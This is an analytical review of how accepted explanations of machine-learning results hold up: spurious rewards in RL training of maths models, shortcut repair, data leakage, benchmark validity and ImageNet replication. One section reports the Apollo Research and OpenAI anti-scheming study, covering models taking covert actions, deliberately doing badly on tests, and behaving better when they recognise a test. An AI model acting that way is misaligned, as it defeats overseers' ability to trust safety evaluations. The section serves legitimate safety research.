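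Both studies depend on heat maps, and the watermark experiment is a reason to be cautious about them. A heat map could highlight a bright patch of background even if the model had flagged the part because of its scratch. Clark and colleagues tested only classifiers trained with labels, so it is unclear how far their result carries over.

### Repairing a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for repairing a classifier that has learned a shortcut, three of which used explanations of the classifier's decisions. They created small sets of training pictures in which a misleading cue almost always matched the right answer.

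The explanation-based methods generally worked better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters a picture slightly until the classifier's answer changes, then uses the altered pictures for further training. Sidney Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

The other four methods need to know which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried them both with the correct information and with groups found by SpRAy, which had sorted the horse pictures neatly. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. The second problem is serious because a shortcut is hardest to notice when nearly every picture fits it.

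The same shortage made it difficult to tell whether a repair had worked. The pictures used to compare repaired classifiers and adjust their settings contained the same misleading pattern as the training pictures. Very few of them showed a case where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a horse without a tag, so they were an unreliable basis for choosing between repairs.

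## Recent language models: gains in mathematics and good behaviour in safety tests

When further training raises a model's score, researchers usually credit whatever they designed the training to teach. Two cases from 2025 and 2026, one in mathematics and the other in tests for covert behaviour, put that kind of explanation in doubt.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares solutions to the same problem. A solution with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

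Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the words in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

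The accepted explanation of the resulting gains is that the model learns to reason better because the program rewards correct answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the standard interpretation in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. From the start, several groups suspected instead that the training mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

### Rewards handed out at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

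| Solutions that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward keeps everything about the training except information about which answers are right, the supposed cause of the gain. It still produced almost three quarters of that gain. When Shao and colleagues changed the probability of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1%, the model still gained 15 to 20 points. With a probability of zero, the model didn't change, as the formula predicts.

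Three quarters of the ordinary gain need not have the same cause as the placebo gain, because the model could reach similar scores in different ways. There is some sign that it did. Before training, the model wrote code in its solutions to 325 of the 500 problems. After 150 steps, that number had fallen to 237 with true rewards and risen to 410 with random ones.

Unlike Qwen, the Llama and OLMo families of open models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Much of the research on this kind of training had used only Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use little or no correct feedback and found the same pattern, with large gains for Qwen and few for other models.

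The results also depended on the test. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### A habit of writing code

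Shao and colleagues looked for something that training could amplify without the correct answers. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program and then predicts its output, although it cannot run the code. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code, compared with 28.0% when they did not. Under training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing code eventually rose from 65% to 95.6%.

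If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this switch would have raised the overall score to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

or by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. The calculation is crude because the model may have chosen code for easier problems. An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

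They also tried to block the habit by withholding rewards from solutions that contained the word "python". Rewarding the answer format then no longer helped, as the explanation predicts. But rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating less.

### How random rewards could strengthen a habit

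Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, because of a limit on updates called clipping. Random rewards push a word's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel. With clipping, GRPO stops counting a push once it has changed the probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an upward push, but downward pushes stop counting below 0.68. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can stop pushes in both directions.

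Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards when they switched clipping off, although some individual runs still improved. In June 2025 they presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as their explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with much the same settings. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of the words, and they calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

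The calculation is less decisive than the experiment because random pushes partly cancel over many steps, while a small push in a constant direction keeps adding up. In the simplest case, n random pushes add up to about √n times the size of one, and n steady pushes 1/17 as large add up to n/17 times that size. The two totals are equal when n is 289, close to the 300 steps for which Shao and colleagues trained. The experiment shows that random rewards can raise the score without clipping, but runs varied so much in both studies that a handful of them may not show clipping's average effect.

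### Memorised test problems

A model that has already seen the test problems and their solutions might need little help to repeat them. Wu and colleagues tested whether models had seen MATH-500 by giving them the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

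Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but that alone doesn't show that memory caused the gains. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems, and trained the model on 700 that took five calculation steps and 700 that took ten. The model improved steadily with true rewards. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

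The researchers conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorised problems rather than general mathematical ability. But besides being new, the problems they used to test this are long strings of arithmetic with answers such as 6490.42220471333. To train the model on them at all, the researchers had to replace the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives credit for near misses. Even if the model had memorised nothing, a habit that helps with ordinary competition problems might not help with these.

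Yan and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of recall. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising. For an answer of T words, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log P(word | everything before it)]

so a model that gives every word a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2. As training with wrong rewards went on, the Qwen model's perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 but rose for the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama, both rose. The Qwen model was thus becoming surer of the answers while getting worse at modelling the text around them, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a shortcut from the problem to a memorised answer. By strengthening or weakening particular units in its middle layers, they could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated tests.

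This is good evidence that those units matter, but Yan and colleagues partly assume what they want to show. They count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They also treat a second test, MinervaMath, as an example of contamination because scores on it changed so much. In the experiment with truncated problems, the Qwen model completed only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems exactly, compared with 0% for Llama, so there is little independent evidence that Qwen had memorised them.

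The model's memory and its habit of using code are also hard to separate. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning and valid Python code in its correct answers to truncated problems, which suggests that it had seen worked solutions. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when a familiar problem had new numbers, which a memorised answer would not allow, but stopped using code when the problem was retold as a different story. It may have memorised both particular answers and methods tied to familiar wording.

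### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may reflect ability the model had before training. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much worse when they wrapped each problem in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns. The model had never trained on that format. Much of its apparent improvement only recovered the score it could already reach without the template. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could considerably raise the model's score before training.

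Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a good prompt achieves without training. Starting scores for the same model can differ widely between studies. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, but at 4.8% in a study by Lv and colleagues.

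A low starting score makes every kind of training look better, so it can explain why random and true rewards produced similar gains. This explanation also fits the failure of random rewards in models that had no unusual weakness with the prompt format. But Wu and colleagues found some effect of random rewards that they could not attribute to the format.

### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their solutions are right to begin with. If n of G solutions are right, they define the damage as the advantage that right solutions should have received but lost through random rewards. On average it is

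n(G − n)/G

For 16 solutions, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The formula is symmetrical, however, so the damage is also 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct solutions. The formula also measures only what the model loses by not getting true rewards. Random rewards give correct solutions an average advantage of zero, so smaller damage can explain why a strong model suffers less, but not why it improves.

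Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen. A smaller and weaker Qwen-Math model did not show similar gains, so weaker models may indeed benefit less.

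Chen and colleagues also take this as evidence against memorisation, although they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base version and its teacher. Better evidence comes from *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which reports that a Llama model gained from uninformative rewards on two other sets of reasoning tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, while writing almost no code before or after training. This counts against both Qwen's memorisation and its habit of writing code as general explanations, though either could still explain the results on MATH-500.

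### The same solutions for two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, directly tested whether a strong model improves because it writes better solutions. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on higher-quality, more specialised texts. Each version wrote a set of solutions, and the researchers assigned these random rewards once and stored them. They then trained both versions on each stored set, with 16 runs for each combination, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

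| Version that wrote the solutions | Version trained on them | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same material, so the quality of the solutions can't fully explain the gains. Memorised test answers can't explain gains on new problems, although the later version may have trained on similar problems in the specialised texts.

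In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random strings of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never rose above 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from training that contained none. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but does not fully use. Some of the improvement might have come from the model following the instruction better, since the instruction also prescribed how to write the final answer.

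The striking scores come from the best runs, and the average gains are much smaller. This matters especially with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score does use that information. A single run trained on random rewards, chosen in advance, would usually have been disappointing.

### The state of the dispute in late 2026

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies published in October, treat the cause of these gains as an open question. Their account of checking errors shows why the gains are so puzzling. If a checker rewards a share a of wrong solutions and rejects a share b of right ones, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

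J = 1 − a − b

If a coin toss decides the rewards, a = b = 0.5 and J is 0, so the model should learn nothing on average. Using a different training method, Lv and colleagues got this result with Qwen2.5-7B, which did not learn when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions. When they reversed 40%, J was 0.2, and the model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no errors. The correct rewards clearly taught the model something or brought out something in it, even though many other rewards were wrong.

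No rival explanation accounts for all the results. The code habit doesn't explain the Llama and OLMo gains, memorised answers don't explain improvement on new problems, and clipping doesn't explain gains in runs without it. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the code habit, memorised answers and an unsuitable prompt together explain most of the placebo gain better than newly learned mathematics does. The accepted explanation fits the results better on AIME 2025 and the generated arithmetic, where true rewards helped much more than random ones.

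One alternative, memorisation, was already known but had been overlooked. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that had found signs of test problems in the training data of several language models, including early versions of Qwen. However, the finding that random rewards do nearly as well as true ones seems to have surprised everyone. In the version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues recommend including such rewards as a routine control. This control can show that the accepted explanation is incomplete before anyone has thought of another, whereas a challenge set requires researchers to state the alternative first.

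### Fewer covert actions, or better recognition of tests

In the second case, the developers published the rival explanation with their result. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported the result in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They were concerned with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a measurable substitute.

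The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Here the principles forbade covert actions. The researchers tested the models in more than 180 simulated situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

The natural explanation for the low rate of bad behaviour is that the models had learned to follow the principles, but models that behaved well only because they recognised a safety test would produce the same rate. The models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be a test of their behaviour, and these remarks became more common after the training.

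To test whether this recognition affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited the statements about being tested in the models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because situations that look like tests may also give the models less reason to act covertly.

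The experiment shows that recognising a test can lower the rate of covert actions, but not how much of the fall recognition caused. Suppose, as an extreme case, that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training changed only how often it recognises one. The share of tests it fails to recognise would then have to fall by the same factor as the rate of covert actions, which fell from 13% to 0.4%, or about 32 times. If o3 had missed half the tests before training, it would have to miss only about 1.5% afterwards. Recognition on that scale would be surprising, so the training probably changed the behaviour in other ways too. But a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, and counting such remarks can't rule this out.

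Apollo Research and OpenAI concluded that they could not rule out recognition as a partial cause of the improvement. They also warned that the method depends on being able to read the models' reasoning, which already departed from ordinary English in places.

Later that month, Anthropic reported a related experiment in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers weakened internal signals associated with recognising a test, rather than editing the written reasoning, and misaligned behaviour increased in some evaluations. This supports the idea that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, even when the model doesn't mention the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a different model from o3, with different training, and changing internal signals can affect more than test recognition. It is still unknown how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% would remain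 if o3 took every situation to be real.

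## How often accepted explanations fail: surveys and replications

The cases of the tagged horse photographs and the X-rays that could be traced to their hospital became well known because an accepted explanation failed. A collection of such cases can't show how often explanations fail, because it omits those that survived a check and those that nobody checked. Suppose researchers have published ten cases in which an explanation failed. The failure rate would be one in two if they had examined 20 explanations to find those cases, but only one in 200 if they had examined 2,000, and the published cases alone don't show how many they examined.

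A failure rate based on all published checks, including those the explanation survived, will still be too high if survivals are harder to publish. Suppose researchers check 200 explanations and ten fail. If all ten failures are published but only 19 of the 190 survivals are, the published failure rate will be 10 out of 29, or 34%, when the true rate is 5%.

Researchers also choose which explanations to check, and the ones they doubt probably fail more often than others. Niven and Kao, for example, looked for cue words because BERT's score seemed suspiciously good. But published failures can also understate how often explanations fail, because many doubtful explanations are never checked and each check can reveal only some of the possible alternatives.

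### COVID-19 imaging studies

A systematic review avoids some of this selection by collecting papers on a topic whatever their results. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The search returned 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant. The team then excluded papers that fell short on two checklists for imaging research, mostly for omitting essential details. For example, 61% of the rejected deep learning papers did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model.

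Roberts and colleagues assessed the remaining 61 papers with PROBAST, a standard tool for judging prediction studies. They found a high risk of bias in 54 and too little information to rule it out in the other seven. Only 13 papers reported external validation, and one of those had tested its model on data also used for training. Some studies compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not, so a network could have succeeded by telling adults from children. The journal version of the review, summarised in Healthcare in Europe's *machine learning for covid 19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, covers 62 studies and also concludes that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

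This count covers studies that could not exclude a rival explanation. Roberts and colleagues did not test what the networks relied on, whereas DeGrave and colleagues did so for networks built in the same way. A network from a badly designed study may still have learned real signs of disease. The 61 papers were the best documented of the 319, so the share with a high risk of bias may be different among the rest.

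### Leakage across the sciences

Data leakage is a misleading link between a model's inputs and the right answers, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It usually makes a model look better than it is. One study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients put tissue images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Another predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

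Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 reviews that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews (project website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Princeton University).

The total depends heavily on the criterion for counting a paper. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, reported 329 papers from 20 reviews, more than the published article found in 22. The preprint counted all 62 of the COVID-19 papers reviewed by Roberts and colleagues, while the website counts 16 of them, so Kapoor and Narayanan must have changed their criterion.

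The total of 648 affected papers also does not give a rate, because 21 of the 41 reviews list affected papers without saying how many they examined. The other 20 reviews examined 1,014 papers in total and found problems in 560, or 55%. But the share ranges from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two other fields, and one review of legal research supplies 156 of the 560. Without that review, the share is 48%. Researchers are also more likely to review a field if there are errors to report, and Kapoor and Narayanan are more likely to include such a review. They describe their published figure as a lower bound on the number of affected papers and say that it does not come from a coherent sample.

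Most of these papers are also among the studies that could not exclude a rival explanation. According to the website, a claim that fails in this way is not necessarily wrong, because it may lack adequate evidence or hold in fewer circumstances. Many types of leakage also differ from a shortcut such as the source tag. With the tag, the score still correctly predicted performance on new photographs from the same source, but when a test set overlaps with the training data, the score is unreliable even for new data from the same source.

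Kapoor and Narayanan did overturn some claims in a smaller study of civil war prediction, where political scientists believed that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a much older method. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, they identified 15 papers that met their criteria, 12 of which came with complete code and data. They checked the code of all 12, corrected the errors and repeated the analyses. Four papers contained errors, and these were exactly the four that claimed complex models were better. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information from the test set into the training. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four. Finding the errors required the code as well as the papers.

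### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445.

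Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers' judgments were themselves uncertain. Two reviewers assessed each of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance:

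κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of answers on which the reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. The average κ was 0.524, equivalent to 76% agreement on a yes-or-no question.

Bean and colleagues recorded what the papers reported and did not test the models, so the 46.6% of papers without evidence of validity may include valid benchmarks. The figure also does not measure how often explanations were overturned. Reporting such evidence does not guarantee validity either. The SNLI paper reported a careful check of its labels, but many labels could still be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Bean and colleagues also examined one benchmark in detail, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics, although exposure to the problems in training had probably raised models' scores. They were less sure what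 it showed about logical reasoning in general.

*Measuring what Matters* recommends comparing benchmarks with one another, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 of them. A benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different ones (discriminant validity). Applying one procedure to many benchmarks avoids selecting only the notorious ones. But scores on two benchmarks that can be solved with the same shortcut would also correlate, so agreement can't establish that either measures the intended ability.

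### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Hundreds of papers had reported results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, and scores had risen over time. The accepted explanation was that networks had become better at classifying new photographs. Many people suspected adaptive overfitting, in which researchers gradually fit their methods to one test set by keeping whatever raises the score, but this explanation largely failed when researchers tested it.

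A test score can overstate performance on new data even if nobody trains a model on the test items. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) mentions a way to inflate a score deliberately. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only each sheet's score. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by a majority vote among the sheets. The resulting answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

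Researchers had suspected in print for years that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) called this well known and cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested it by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. They then tested models from about a decade of research:

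| Test and model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
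| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Over all the models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. To see what could have caused the drop, let R̂ and R̂′ be a model's average errors on the old and new tests, and R and R′ its expected errors for the populations behind them. Then

R̂′ − R̂ = (R − R̂) + (R′ − R) + (R̂′ − R′)

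The first bracket is large if researchers have overfitted to the old test, and the second is large if the new photographs are systematically harder. The last is the new test's sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 photographs and so can't explain an 11-point drop.

A single model's scores cannot separate overfitting from harder pictures, so Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Researchers had developed the later ones after more years of tuning on the old test. If that tuning had produced their gains, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on new pictures. The relation between the scores was close to a straight line:

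ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A rise from 70% to 80% on the old ImageNet test therefore corresponds to a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new test. The gain is slightly larger on the new pictures, which the researchers could not have tuned their models to.

The steep slope for CIFAR-10 depends partly on measuring accuracy in percentage points. The best network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the much weaker random features model's error rate less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The best network therefore lost fewer percentage points, but its error grew by a larger factor. Better models were still far more accurate on the new test.

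### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues suspected that their pictures were slightly harder than the originals. They had asked workers to select the photographs that showed a given class, and recorded the share of workers who chose each one. For the main test set, they tried to match how often workers chose the original photographs, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When they instead used the photographs that workers chose most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source.

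In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that the matching had introduced a bias. Only about ten workers judged each new photograph, so the share who chose it is a noisy measure of its clarity. Suppose 80% of all workers would choose a clear photograph and 60% would choose an unclear one, and that three quarters of the originals are clear but only a quarter of the new candidates are. Among photographs that eight of ten workers chose, the share of all workers who would choose them then averages 78% for the originals and 69% for the candidates, so the new photographs are less clear on average than the originals they were matched to.

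After measuring the shares again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. Some of the remainder could still be adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount. But 3.6 points is small compared with the 26-point gap between AlexNet and the best network on the old test.

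The surviving explanation is limited to the claim that higher scores reflected progress on new photographs of the same kind. The new photographs also came from Flickr, so they probably contained the same textures and backgrounds as the old ones, and a network that relied on these would have kept its rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet provides much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how accurate they are at image classification in general. They cite a study in which six methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on ImageNot, a different collection. However, the gains between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels for each ImageNet picture.

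### Reused tests elsewhere

Recht and colleagues could not draw new pictures from exactly the same population as the old ones. Kaggle avoids this problem because its organisers keep part of the test data hidden until a competition ends. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and hidden scores in about a hundred competitions, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This finding contrasts with the 2014 paper, which had used Kaggle as its main example of the danger. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes the result as a deep surprise to its authors.

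Several things may limit overfitting from test set reuse. Researchers usually build on a new method only if it beats the previous best, so they learn less about the test set than they would by scoring random answers on it. The networks they try are also similar, and those tested on CIFAR-10 made many of the same mistakes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds a theoretical reason, that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels.

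*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings directly on the test set as common practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed tuning runs from several earlier studies, covering many datasets and learning methods, and found overtuning in about 40% of the runs. Overtuning occurs when a search chooses settings that look better on the tuning data but do worse on new data than settings it had already tried. The 40% is a real rate because the analysis included both successful and unsuccessful runs, but it measures how often tuning runs fail, not how often explanations of what models have learned fail.

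Some explanations of what models have learned have also partly survived testing. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of language-inference items, RoBERTa usually changed its answers correctly. In the X-ray swaps, three of the five models clearly used the X-ray. But researchers chose those models and tasks because they were already suspicious, so these results can't be combined with the failures to estimate how often explanations fail.

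### What a failure rate would require

To estimate how often accepted explanations fail, researchers would need a list of explanations chosen before anyone knew which would fail. They could, for example, collect every paper from one year's main conferences that attributes a high score to a particular ability, and draw 100 at random. They would apply the same checks to all 100 and publish every result. These checks could include removing part of the input, editing test items and using data from another source. The civil war study comes closest, but it covers only one kind of error and only papers that shared their code.

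The sample is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If the 12 papers are treated as a random sample, finding errors in 4 of them is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%. With 20 failures among 100 explanations, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%.

Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because many rival explanations account for only part of a score. On the simple assumption used earlier, the language-inference model DIIN answered about a fifth of the items without using the premise. The accepted explanation of its score would fail if researchers allowed at most 10% of such items, but not if they allowed up to 50%.

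The resulting rate would still depend on how good the checks were. Suppose 30 of the 100 explanations are wrong, and the checks detect 60% of the wrong ones but also reject 5% of the sound ones. Researchers would count 18 true failures and three or four false ones, about 22 in all, and would miss 12 wrong explanations. They could estimate how much their checks miss by planting known shortcuts in training data, as Clark and colleagues did with watermarks on images of cats and dogs, and counting how many the checks find. But planted shortcuts may be easier to detect than ones nobody has thought of, so this could overestimate how well the checks work.

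## What the cases show about accepting a hypothesis after a test

Nobody knows how often accepted explanations of a model's success are wrong. In the known failures, researchers had a high score and an explanation that fitted it, and they had ruled out the other explanations they could think of, usually lucky guessing and memorisation. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether this is a good enough reason to believe an explanation.

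### Stanford's argument from history

Kyle Stanford's argument about eliminative inference, which he expanded in a book in 2006, has four steps:

1. Eliminating competitors is a reliable way to reach the truth only if scientists have considered all the likely ones.
2. In the past they often had not. Again and again, scientists knew of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence, and their successors found very different ones that the same evidence supported just as well.
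3. Today's theories may be better than the old ones, but today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of all the likely ones.
4. So today's fundamental theories probably have serious competitors that nobody has thought of, and ruling out the known ones is not a good reason to believe them.

Matthew Sample's *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2015) describes one of Stanford's main examples. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body produces particles that collect in the reproductive cells and pass on the features of that part. In 1875 Francis Galton proposed instead that parents hand down hereditary material that does not come from the parts of their bodies, so parent and child are alike because the same material shaped both. According to Stanford, Darwin never thought of this idea, although it would have explained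 his evidence equally well.

Konstantinou (2022) points out limits to the argument in seminar notes on *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*. Stanford doubts elimination mainly for theories about parts of nature that are hard to reach, such as the origin of life, and trusts it in many other settings. Konstantinou adds that fast communication, peer review and specialisation have made science more reliable, which weakens the third step.

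Philip Kitcher demands that doubters first produce a rival hypothesis. This demand works less well against Stanford than against general scepticism, because Stanford offers past failures as evidence that unknown rivals exist. Similarly, a proofreader who has found new misprints on each of ten readings has reason to expect more on the eleventh, even without knowing where they are.

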